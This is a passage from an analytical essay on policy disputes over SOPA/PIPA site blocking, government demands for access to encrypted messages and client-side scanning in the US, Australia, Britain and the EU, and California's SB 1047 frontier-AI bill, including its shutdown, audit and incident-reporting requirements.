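Michael O'Leary of the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that engineers could change DNSSEC to work with the bills. They were perhaps half right, since a new standard could have let a server report that the law had blocked a name. But letting a provider substitute a different number is much harder to make safe, because a provider that can do it for a court can also do it for other reasons, and so can anyone who breaks into its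 servers.

### Getting around the filter

A DNS filter leaves a site online but stops some servers from returning its IP address. Crocker and colleagues listed several ways around the filter. Users could type the IP address instead of the site's name, or save that address in a small file that the computer checks before DNS. A browser add-on called MafiaaFire already redirected people from seized domain names to the sites' new addresses.

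Users could also switch to a different DNS server. Tens of millions of servers answered requests from anybody, many of them outside the United States. Changing the setting in Windows took one line of code, so a pirate site could offer to do it with a click. Castro had argued that Americans would not trust foreign servers. The five answered that somebody who wanted a free film would care more about the film than about who ran the server, and might not know that the setting had changed.

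They had some evidence that blocking a domain name achieves little. After federal agents seized TVShack.net, traffic to the pirates' servers seemed to fall only briefly. Rojadirecta.com also lost its name, and its replacement, rojadirecta.es, soon drew about as many visitors. But in these cases audiences followed a site to a new name, and the five gave no estimate of how many people would change their DNS settings.

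Much of their security argument depended on that number. If someone switches to a server run by criminals, the criminals can see and redirect every later lookup. A teenager might switch to get free music, and a parent who then used the same computer for banking could land on a fake site. Internet providers would also see fewer of their customers' lookups, which help them spot infected computers.

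The more people evaded the filter, the less it would reduce piracy and the more of these harms it would cause. The five reasonably expected evasion to be common, but Congress could have believed them and still thought that some reduction in piracy was worth some extra fraud.

### The bystanders and the sponsors' replies

Clipper's opponents had mostly argued that key escrow would not achieve its purpose. Opponents of SOPA and PIPA made the same argument about those bills, but put more weight on harm to people who had nothing to do with piracy. They argued that the bills would harm ordinary users' security, lawful speech and small websites.

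Filtering threatens lawful speech because it is imprecise. Many unrelated sites can share one IP address, so a provider that blocks the address blocks all of them. One domain name can also cover thousands of people's pages, as on a blogging service. Crocker and colleagues cited a case in which federal agents seized mooo.com and mistakenly cut off more than 84,000 sites under that name.

Floyd Abrams, a constitutional lawyer on the sponsors' side, told a House subcommittee that courts had long used injunctions against copyright infringement. Both bills applied the usual federal rule, under which a site's owner gets notice and a chance to be heard before a preliminary injunction. Abrams conceded that blocking a whole site over a few infringements would raise the most troubling free-speech questions, but supporters maintained that neither bill allowed this. However, the procedure protected only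 owners who appeared in court, and many foreign owners would not. Someone whose lawful blog shared the domain name would not be a party to the case.

Small websites faced a different risk, mostly from SOPA. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a site that hosts users' material keeps its protection from liability even if it does not monitor that material. Critics said that SOPA's definitions would force such sites to police their users, and that an accusation alone could cost a site its income. Yeh reports one supporter's reply that payment and advertising firms had no reason to obey bad notices, since they would lose a customer with each site they dropped. But American Express and other firms had already warned Leahy that even PIPA's court process would become "a one-sided litigation machine".

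O'Leary replied more broadly that many of the same critics had predicted disaster after the DMCA, and the internet had thrived. This was a fair reason to discount their confidence, but it did not answer the technical objection about how DNSSEC worked.

On December 12, 2011, Representative Lamar Smith, SOPA's author and the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, offered a long amendment that met many of the complaints:

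- It limited the bill to foreign sites and confined each order to the infringing part of a site.
- It removed the procedure that let rights holders bypass the courts.
- It dropped the language about sites that merely facilitate infringement.
- It deleted the explicit demand for DNS filtering. Providers still had to block access, but they could choose the least burdensome method and did not have to do anything that would harm the security of DNS.

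The 83 engineers rejected this three days later in a letter published by EFF (2011). They extended their warning to censorship through "the DNS, proxies, firewalls, or any other method", and also feared for engineers who built systems that could not easily comply. Their claim was much broader than the one Crocker and colleagues had argued in detail, although Crocker's co-authors Kaminsky and Vixie also signed the letter.

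The technical paper supported PIPA's goals and recommended its remedies other than DNS filtering. One of its five authors described them all as strong advocates of property rights in an October 2011 post on the internet-infrastructure site CircleID. Some engineers noticed the difference in tone between the paper and EFF's text. In the mailing-list thread *EFF call for signatures from Internet engineers against censorship*, Suresh Ramasubramanian complained that EFF's text had "way too much propaganda" and urged network operators to endorse the technical paper.

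The experts were still far more united than the legislators. Leonard Napolitano of Sandia National Laboratories, a government research center, told Representative Zoe Lofgren in November that the filtering rules would harm cybersecurity and delay DNSSEC. The technical replies Yeh reported came from a film industry executive and a think-tank analyst.

### From the hearing to the postponement

The House Judiciary Committee held its hearing on SOPA on November 16, 2011. It invited the MPAA, Google and the drug company Pfizer, among others, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Blast House Anti-Piracy Bill’s DNS Filtering Provisions* (2011). Pfizer had an interest because the bill also dealt with counterfeit medicines. The committee met on December 15 and 16 to consider 60 amendments but adjourned without finishing.

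On December 17 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader of the Senate, moved to get past Senator Ron Wyden's hold on PIPA, with a vote set for January 24. The same day Wyden, Cantwell and Jerry Moran, a Republican, introduced a rival bill, the OPEN Act, so opponents could now say they had their own answer to piracy. It would have let the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, order foreign pirate sites to stop. Rights holders could then have used the order to cut off the sites' payments and advertising, but the bill would not have required anyone to filter DNS or search results.

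In January the sponsors gave up most of what the engineers had attacked. On January 12 Leahy offered to have the effects of DNS filtering studied before it began, and the next day Smith announced that he would take it out of SOPA. On January 14 the White House replied to a petition asking President Obama to veto SOPA. The White House said it still wanted a law against foreign piracy but would not support one that reduced free expression, increased cybersecurity risk or undermined innovation online, the same three objections opponents had been making.

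The blackout of January 18 lasted 24 hours, and organizers counted about 115,000 participating sites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported 162 million views of its blackout page and said that more than eight million people had used it to look up their representatives. Google, which stayed online, reported about seven million signatures on its petition. All of these totals come from the campaigners. The eight million lookups are a better guide to political pressure than the page views, because many of Wikipedia's readers live outside the United States.

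Legislators reacted within hours. In a tally of members' public positions kept by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, supporters fell overnight from 80 to about 65, while opponents rose from 31 to more than 100. Most of the new opponents were therefore members who had not previously taken a side.

On January 20 Reid postponed the Senate vote on PIPA "in light of recent events". Moments later, Smith postponed SOPA until there was wider agreement on a solution. Congress did not revive either bill, and it did not pass the OPEN Act.

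### What the link maps show

Benkler and colleagues tried to find out how an obscure bill had become a national controversy. They used Media Cloud, a tool for analyzing online news, to collect stories about COICA, SOPA and PIPA from September 2010 to the end of January 2012. They divided the period into slices and mapped which sources linked to which in each one, to see whose work others were drawing on as the debate grew. They also coded material by hand and held informal interviews. The Berkman Center at Harvard published the study and built an interactive map from it.

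E Pluribus Unum's *Berkman Center maps networked public sphere's role in SOPA/PIPA debate* (2013) singled out the finding that small technology news sites, established advocacy groups and individuals had done the work of the press by informing the public, and that traditional media had then amplified them. Benkler and colleagues used the term "attention backbone" for the way busier sites passed on the work of more obscure ones.

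This is good evidence about where the arguments came from and how they spread, but weak evidence about why Congress stopped. Links show what writers paid attention to, but not a lobbyist's visit, a donor's call or a party leader's private count of votes, and the map could look the same whether or not those mattered. The study also doesn't compare SOPA and PIPA with a bill that drew similar attention online and passed anyway.

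The maps are evidence against the idea that one company ran the campaign from the start, since its pages should then have been at the center early on. But they don't rule it out, because a company's donation to an advocacy group would not appear as a link.

### Company lobbying and the split among Democrats

Boing Boing, a blog that had itself gone dark on January 18, argued in *Report shows how the anti-SOPA fight came from the bottom up* (2013) that a public outcry came first and allowed Google to lend its support. It rejected the view of some Washington commentators that the public had mattered less than it seemed, and described them as believing that Google, Wikipedia or somebody similar had led the fight.

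Boing Boing's version doesn't fit the dates very well. By May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, was comparing the blocking of domain names to Chinese censorship. Yeh's briefing, finished on the day of the postponement, allowed for both explanations. Its summary mentions "intense lobbying against the legislation", while the main text credits the online protests, greater public awareness and unfavorable news coverage.

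Lobbying alone probably would not have stopped the bills. Companies objected throughout 2011, yet that year a Senate committee approved PIPA, a House committee began amending SOPA and Reid scheduled a vote. The new events in January were the sponsors' retreat on DNS, the White House statement and the blackout. But the companies' influence is hard to separate from the public's. Reddit and Google decided what their visitors would see on January 18, and the engineers could not have reached so many people without them. Part of the companies' political power was that they could get their visitors to call Congress.

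Democrats were also divided. Reid and Leahy wanted PIPA, Wyden and Cantwell obstructed it, and the Democratic White House had doubts. The party had close ties to both Hollywood and Silicon Valley, which gave its leaders a good reason to avoid a vote. But Wyden had placed his hold in May, eight months before Reid postponed the vote, and the split had not kept Reid from scheduling it.

Republicans were divided as well. Moran and Rand Paul joined Wyden's hold, and Marco Rubio, who had cosponsored PIPA, withdrew his support on the day of the blackout. ProPublica's *H.R.3261* page lists 31 cosponsors for SOPA, 16 Democrats and 15 Republicans. The official *Bill Summary & Status* page lists 23, and withdrawals may explain the difference.

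Each of these causes seems to have had a different effect. Wyden's hold delayed PIPA, which the Senate might otherwise have voted on before most people had heard of it. The engineers' argument helped to get DNS filtering out of SOPA, though online campaigners had also been pressing the sponsors since November. The blackout then made supporting the bills look politically dangerous to members who had given them little thought. By then both sponsors had backed away from DNS filtering, so the engineers' best argument cannot by itself explain the bills' collapse. Fear of censorship, which more people could understand, probably mattered more on the day of the blackout.

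### Site blocking after SOPA

In 2011, a British court ordered an internet provider to block a pirate site, and courts and regulators in many countries have since ordered similar blocks. The domain name system still works, so the engineers' broadest warnings look too strong. Their narrower warning about blocking the wrong sites has held up better. In October 2024, for example, Italy's national anti-piracy system cut off access to Google Drive for several hours.

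Site blocking stayed off the agenda in the United States until January 2025, when Lofgren introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act. Lofgren, a Democrat from the San Jose area, had been one of SOPA's leading opponents in the House. Senators followed that summer with a draft called Block BEARD. In September 2026, the Republican Darrell Issa introduced the American Copyright Protection Act, as Van der Sar reported in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*. Issa had also opposed SOPA and introduced the House version of the OPEN Act on the day of the blackout.

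Lofgren's proposal and the Senate draft then became a single bill, the DEFEND IP Act, which Lofgren and Ben Cline, a Republican, introduced on September 24. Its lead sponsors in the Senate are Thom Tillis, Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn and Adam Schiff. Blackburn and Schiff, both House members in 2011, were among SOPA's first sponsors.

The sponsors of the new bill, DEFEND IP, now use the opponents' arguments to support it. In Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the sponsors say that earlier efforts failed because they lacked due process, threatened free speech and risked harming legitimate websites. DEFEND IP requires a court order for every block and lets the provider choose the blocking method. Smith's amendment of December 2011 had already offered that choice.

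The two current bills differ most over virtual private networks (VPNs), services that route a user's traffic through another server and can make it appear to come from another country. Van der Sar compared the bills' terms in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*.

| | Issa's bill | DEFEND IP Act |
|---|---|---|
| VPNs | Covered | Exempt if the firm provides only VPN service |
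| Smallest broadband provider covered | 100,000 monthly users | 50,000 subscribers |
| DNS services | Covered above 100,000 monthly users | Public services with revenue over $100 million |
| Protection of providers from damages | Yes | No |
| Compensation for blocking the wrong site | Up to $250,000 if the rights holder made the error | None |

Both approaches have the problem that Crocker and colleagues described. Exempting VPNs lets anyone who has one get around a block, while covering them extends the law to a tool that many people use for ordinary privacy and security. Van der Sar, in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*, also pointed out that Issa's bill does not define how a VPN should block access from the United States.

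Issa's bill would do more for the firms that have to block sites. Besides protecting them from damages, it would require courts to order that their costs be reimbursed, including staff time. That could give internet providers a reason to leave any new coalition against site blocking. The offers on encryption exports in the 1990s were meant to have a similar effect.

EFF opposes both bills. In *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, Mullin (2026) argues, as the engineers did in 2011, that site blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Trendacosta (2026) makes EFF's case against the DEFEND IP Act in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*. Both bills will die if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

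## Encryption proposals since 2014 and how long a defeat lasts

Site blocking stayed off the agenda in Congress for thirteen years after SOPA. Governments have revived demands for access to encrypted messages much sooner, sometimes within months, and in Australia and Britain some of those demands became law.

A defeat is lasting if nobody who can propose a law or issue an order asks for the same power again. In a postponement, the people who wanted the power still want it and are waiting for better timing or more votes. Any claim that a defeat has lasted is therefore provisional, and it also depends on how narrowly one defines the power. The United States never revived the key escrow program of the 1990s, but police still wanted to read encrypted messages, and by 2014 they were asking for that ability again.

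### The new demand and the experts' answer

In September 2014 Apple released iPhone software that tied the phone's encryption to the owner's passcode, so Apple could no longer unlock phones for police. Around the same time, messaging services were adopting end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo. The FBI's director, James Comey, wanted companies to build in a "front door" for court orders but did not say how it should work. After the *Charlie Hebdo* murders in Paris, British Prime Minister David Cameron said Britain should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a warrant.

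Fifteen computer scientists, most of whom had worked on the 1997 report against key escrow, replied in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They objected to what companies would have to do to guarantee that lawful surveillance orders worked, but not to police carrying out those orders.

Many services use forward secrecy, which means they create a temporary key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. A service that had to decrypt messages for police would need to keep keys that it now deletes. Police access would also make software more complicated, which tends to make it less secure. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the feature, and because police would use it in secret, its flaws would be hard to find. The 1997 warning that stored keys would attract attackers still applied,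 and police wanted access too quickly for the keys to be kept offline or held by several parties.

"Keys Under Doormats" described jurisdiction as possibly the greatest obstacle. For example, it was unclear whether a British developer whose app is used in China would also have to give the Chinese police access.

Comey had offered no design to test, so the paper argued from experience with similar systems. It made a good case that access would be risky, but it could not measure the risk or weigh it against the crimes that police might solve. A breach found in 2024 supported the point about attackers. American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone carriers and had reportedly reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps, the kind of access that CALEA requires.

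### San Bernardino and the Burr-Feinstein draft

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one attacker's work iPhone but not the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a magistrate judge used the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to write software that would turn off the erase feature and let the FBI try passcodes by computer.

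Apple refused, arguing that other courts and governments would demand the same tool. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and many security researchers backed Apple. But in a Pew Research Center poll that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should help unlock the phone and 38% said it should not.

A day before the court hearing in March, the Justice Department asked for a delay because someone outside the government had offered a way to unlock the phone. A week later, the department had unlocked it and dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on whether the government could force a company to write software to help unlock a phone, so Apple won only a postponement of that question.

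In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the Intelligence Committee, released a draft bill that would have required companies to produce readable data, or help produce it, when a court ordered them to. The draft made no exception for end-to-end encryption, so a company that offered it could not have complied. Technology firms, cryptographers and civil liberties groups opposed the draft, Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster it, and the White House would not endorse it. The sponsors never introduced the bill. Three other senators proposed a similar requirement in 2020, and their bill died in committee.

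### Australia's law of 2018

Australian ministers heard the same technical objections. When asked about them in July 2017, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull said that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia." The next government introduced the Assistance and Access bill in September 2018.

The bill let an agency ask a company for help, order it to use an ability it already had, or issue a technical capability notice ordering it to build a new one. Apple, Google, Facebook, cryptographers and lawyers' groups objected. After a parliamentary committee reviewed the bill, the government limited the powers to more serious crimes, required a second minister to approve capability notices, and defined the "systemic weakness" that no company could be required to create. Critics found the definition vague. It did not settle whether a company could weaken one person's phone without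 building a tool that would work on everybody's.

The bill passed on December 6, the last sitting day of the year. Labor, the main opposition party, had wanted further amendments but dropped them so that police would have the powers over Christmas, when the government was warning of terrorist attacks. In the first years afterwards, police forces reported making mostly voluntary requests and issuing no capability notices, but the public figures leave out the intelligence agencies. No major messaging service left the country.

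### Scanning before encryption

Most of the experts' objections in 2015 concerned keys. From 2018, intelligence and police agencies lobbied for a method that does not need the keys at all. With client-side scanning, software on the user's own device checks content before it is encrypted and sent. For known images of child sexual abuse, it works roughly like this:

1. A child protection organization turns each confirmed image into a "perceptual hash", a short fingerprint that stays much the same if somebody resizes or re-encodes the picture.
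2. A company installs the list of fingerprints on its customers' devices with an ordinary software update.
3. Before a device encrypts a picture, the software computes the picture's fingerprint and compares it with the list.
4. If they match, the software alerts the company, which may have a person check the picture before reporting it to the authorities.

This seems to answer the objections in *Keys under doormats*, because nobody stores spare keys, the service can keep deleting temporary ones, and the message still travels encrypted. Apple announced the first concrete design in August 2021. It would have scanned only photos that customers were backing up to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and only for known abuse images.

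Two months later, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that the answer failed. Eleven of its fourteen authors had also written the 2015 paper. The 2021 paper accepted that scanning leaves end-to-end encryption technically intact, but argued that this makes no difference if software has already searched the message. A wiretap normally needs a warrant for a particular suspect, whereas this software would search everyone.

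They also expected it to work badly. Offenders could study the part of the system that sits on the phone to learn how to alter images and avoid a match. Fingerprints can't find new images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Finding those takes machine learning or lists of suspicious words, which make more mistakes. Europol, the EU's police agency, used a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, and the researchers warned that such a list would flag hunters and novelists.

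Their other main worry was that governments would add to the list, which users could not check. They argued that only policy would stop officials from adding political material. This is plausible, especially in authoritarian countries, but it is a prediction about governments, on which cryptographers have less authority than on whether a cipher is secure. A legislator could reasonably answer that the law would restrict the list. Apple abandoned its plan in December 2022.

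### The case for access

Supporters of scanning say it would preserve what companies already do. In Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023), child rights groups pointed out that some internet companies had voluntarily searched for abuse material since at least 2009. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in 2020. When a service adopts end-to-end encryption, the company can no longer see the pictures users send, so most of these reports stop unless software on the device checks the pictures.

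The victims in known images are real children, and each new copy harms them again. Comparing fingerprints also seems a small intrusion, since it doesn't reveal what is in a picture that doesn't match. The academics had warned that people could create false matches to frame someone or swamp the police. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied in its *EU academic letter response* that people can flood fire departments with false alarms too. It said it had used many of the tools for over ten years and had removed millions of images from the internet. That is good evidence that matching works on websites and company servers, but weaker evidence about software on a phone that an offender controls.

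Police argue more broadly that a judge can let them search a suspect's home, car or post, and that a phone should be no different. Like Clipper's defenders, they expect most offenders to use whatever everyone else uses. Two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that access existed. If that is right, a private company's decision to turn on encryption by default, which no legislature voted on, deprives the police of evidence in many ordinary cases.

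Neither side can say how many children scanning would protect. In 2021 Abelson and his co-authors complained that nobody published proper statistics on how many reports led to investigations, prosecutions or convictions. The lack of statistics weakens the case for scanning everyone's phone, but it doesn't show that the existing reports are useless.

### EARN IT and the Online Safety Act

The EARN IT Act, which Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal introduced in March 2020, would have set up a commission, led by the attorney general, to write "best practices" for fighting child abuse material. Companies that ignored them would have risked losing some of their legal protection from lawsuits over what users post. The bill did not mention encryption, but critics expected the commission to treat end-to-end encryption as a bad practice. Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a nonprofit,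 said it could not keep operating in the United States if the bill passed.

That July the Judiciary Committee made the best practices voluntary and adopted an amendment by Senator Patrick Leahy that kept companies from being liable solely for offering encryption. It then approved the bill 22–0. The sponsors reintroduced EARN IT in 2022 and 2023. Those versions let courts consider a company's use of encryption as evidence, and the committee approved both without opposition. None of the three versions was scheduled for a vote of the full Senate, which spared senators from voting publicly against a measure to protect children.

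In Britain, the government controls the parliamentary timetable, and its proposed scanning power became law in the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, even in private messages. Seven messaging services, including WhatsApp and Signal, had signed an open letter against the bill in April 2023. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, had already said that Signal would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption.

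In September a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only if it was technically feasible and the technology met accuracy standards. Signal and WhatsApp stayed. Parliament had required Ofcom to get an expert's report first, but Ofcom kept the power to order scanning. At the end of 2024 it was still consulting on the accuracy standards. The companies' threats may have helped win the minister's assurance, but that assurance does not stop a later government or regulator from deciding that scanning has become feasible.

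### Britain's orders to Apple

The British government already had another power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Ministers can give a company a secret technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. In early 2025 the press reported that Apple had received one concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's own devices. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a court filing later showed that the order would have covered iCloud customers worldwide.

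Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain that February and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. Privacy International and Liberty, two civil liberties groups, brought their own claims, and WhatsApp tried to join the case. In the United States, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about the order, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China.

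*Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's demand for an iCloud backdoor collapsed under American pressure in 2025 and then returned, aimed only at British users. Liberty (2026) announced in August that Apple had brought a second complaint. On November 19 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. It has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

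New British users still can't turn the protection on, and *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reported that existing users will have to turn it off, although Apple had set no deadline. Martin (2026) observed in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple seems to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. Removing an optional feature put much less pressure on the government than Signal's departure would have, because Apple kept its customers and investigators could again ask it for their data. If Signal left, millions of voters could notice and the police would gain nothing.

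### Chat Control

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order platforms to scan for known and new child sexual abuse images and for grooming, including in end-to-end encrypted messages. Critics call it Chat Control. The next day, Article 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022), also signed by companies and security experts, warned of "devastating impacts" on security and privacy.

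The number of scientists opposing the regulation grew. More than 300 had signed EDRi's *Open letter* (2023) by July 2023, and nearly 500 signed another in 2025. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) counted 594 signatories on a new letter on December 1. These totals partly reflect organizing effort, as with the engineers' letter against SOPA, but no comparable group of security researchers has publicly supported the regulation.

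The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on the text. In November 2023 the Parliament voted to protect encrypted messages and to allow scanning orders only as a last resort, with a court's approval. The Council moved much more slowly. A draft of August 2024 made some concessions but kept client-side scanning, according to CEPIS's *Open Letter Calls on Academics*. In July 2025 Denmark, then chairing the Council, put forward a plan that limited scanning to images and web links. According to TechRadar's *Europe’s digital sovereignty at stake*, the plan also exempted government and military accounts, which opponents took as an admission that scanning was unsafe.

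That October, Signal said it would leave the European market if the law forced it to scan messages. Within days the German government said it opposed scanning people not under suspicion, and in November the Council dropped the scanning requirement. It is hard to tell how much Signal's threat mattered, since German ministers were also facing protests and the scientists' objections.

The dispute then moved to voluntary scanning. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo already scan unencrypted messages under an interim law, and the Council wants to make that permission permanent. The Parliament wants mandatory scanning of particular suspects instead. In June 2026 the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the regulation (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, 2026). In July the EU renewed the interim law until April 2028 and explicitly excluded end-to-end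 encrypted messages from it.

The agreement on encryption soon came into doubt. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, described a leaked proposal by Ireland, the Council's current chair, to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. In late November, the Council was considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiating team, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The member states' ambassadors met on December 2, and the negotiators plan to finish on December 8.

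### Why expert agreement stopped some laws

The approvals that each government needed explain more than expert opinion does about why governments succeeded in some places and failed in others. Security experts were nearly united in all these disputes, apart from a few such as the two GCHQ officials, so their agreement can't explain the different outcomes.

| Proposal | Who had to agree | How opponents could block it | Result |
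|---|---|---|---|
| American bills | Committees, both chambers, the president | Keep it off the schedule, or hold 41 votes in the Senate | No law |
| Australia's 2018 Act | Both houses | Persuade Labor to vote against it | Passed with amendments |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Both houses, though the Lords can usually only delay a bill | Persuade the government's own members to rebel | Passed; ministers promised restraint |
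| Britain's notices to Apple | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Go to the tribunal, or get another government to object | First withdrawn; second in court |
| EU regulation | The Parliament and a large majority of member states | Find four states with over 35% of the EU's population | No permanent law after four and a half years |

In Congress and the EU Council, the experts needed to convince only a minority to block a proposal. Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's people, so its opposition counted heavily toward a blocking minority. In Australia and Britain, the experts had to persuade a governing majority or the main opposition party, and they won only amendments and assurances. Even in the EU, votes were sometimes close. In March 2026 the Parliament rejected one form of automated scanning by a single vote, according to a campaigner quoted in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves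 New “Chat Control” Mandate*, a blog post with later updates.

The emotional weight of the harm explains less about which bills passed. EARN IT and the EU proposal both addressed child abuse, about as grave a subject as a legislator can raise, yet EARN IT never reached the Senate floor and the EU still has no permanent law. Grave harms do seem to bring proposals back. Sponsors lose little by trying again, and opponents who would not want to vote against a bill look for procedural ways to stop it. Fear of terrorism helped pass Australia's law, but partly because the opposition had one day to decide. In the United States, a terrorist attack and majority support for the FBI's position produced only a draft bill.

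An unused power is worse for opponents than a bill that keeps failing, because ministers can use it later without another vote that opponents could try to win. Parliament passed the power behind the Apple notices in 2016, but it drew worldwide attention only nine years later. By then, Apple had to fight in a tribunal that at first heard the case in secret. Legislators who accept a scanning power because today's ministers promise restraint are also giving it to later ministers.

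Few of the experts' victories have lasted by the definition at the start. The defeat of key escrow is the strongest candidate, perhaps partly because police had other ways to get data. *Keys under doormats* reports that in 1992 the FBI expected most wiretaps to become unintelligible within three years. Instead, police gained far more data, because people started carrying phones and storing their messages with companies that could read them. Demands for access returned when default encryption began to cut off that data. Police can still break into a single suspect's phone, as the FBI did in 2016, but nobody has found a comparable substitute for scanning millions of private messages, so its supporters have kept asking for it.

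## SB 1047: amendment, coalition and veto

SB 1047 was a California bill meant to stop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, from causing catastrophes. AI researchers were divided over it, whereas security experts had been nearly united over encryption. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times and passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

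### What the final bill required

The bill relied on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. By 2027 a state agency was to start updating both operation counts every year, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

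A developer's duties also covered copies and modified versions of its model. The drafting was careless, because the definition seems to exclude any copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would be nearly all fine-tuned copies.

The bill was concerned with "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
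- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other threats to public safety of comparable gravity

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol similar to the safety frameworks that several AI companies had already published. The protocol would have had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish the protocol but could have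 redacted trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled. It did not include copies that other people had downloaded, so the requirement did not rule out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to any practical use. This ban was the strictest rule in the bill, since most of the others dealt with planning and disclosure.

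From January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, the failure of important controls, or a model acting without a user's request. An incident would have counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

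Under the bill, employees could take their concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, and the company could not stop them or retaliate. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and it applied to warnings about a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law.

The attorney general could sue a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. They applied only if a violation had caused injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

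The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off. The requirement would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about twelve days.

### What changed before passage

The bill had its basic design by March. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes safeguards against critical harm, a state body to oversee developers and a public computing cluster.

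Wiener's first version of SB 1047 had a much wider scope than the amended bill. It set no minimum training cost, and it covered models below the compute threshold if they were likely to perform as well as those above it. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that amendments in June limited the bill to very large models, clarified who was liable for modified versions, and responded to open-source developers' concerns about the shutdown rule.

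The next round of changes followed a letter from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. The timing gave the request some force because the bill was about to go on the committee's suspense file, where Wicks could let it die without giving a reason.

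Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sets standards for a company's safety plan and sues if the plan falls short, even if nothing has gone wrong. The company argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework, and using it for one product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models might well require the wrong things.

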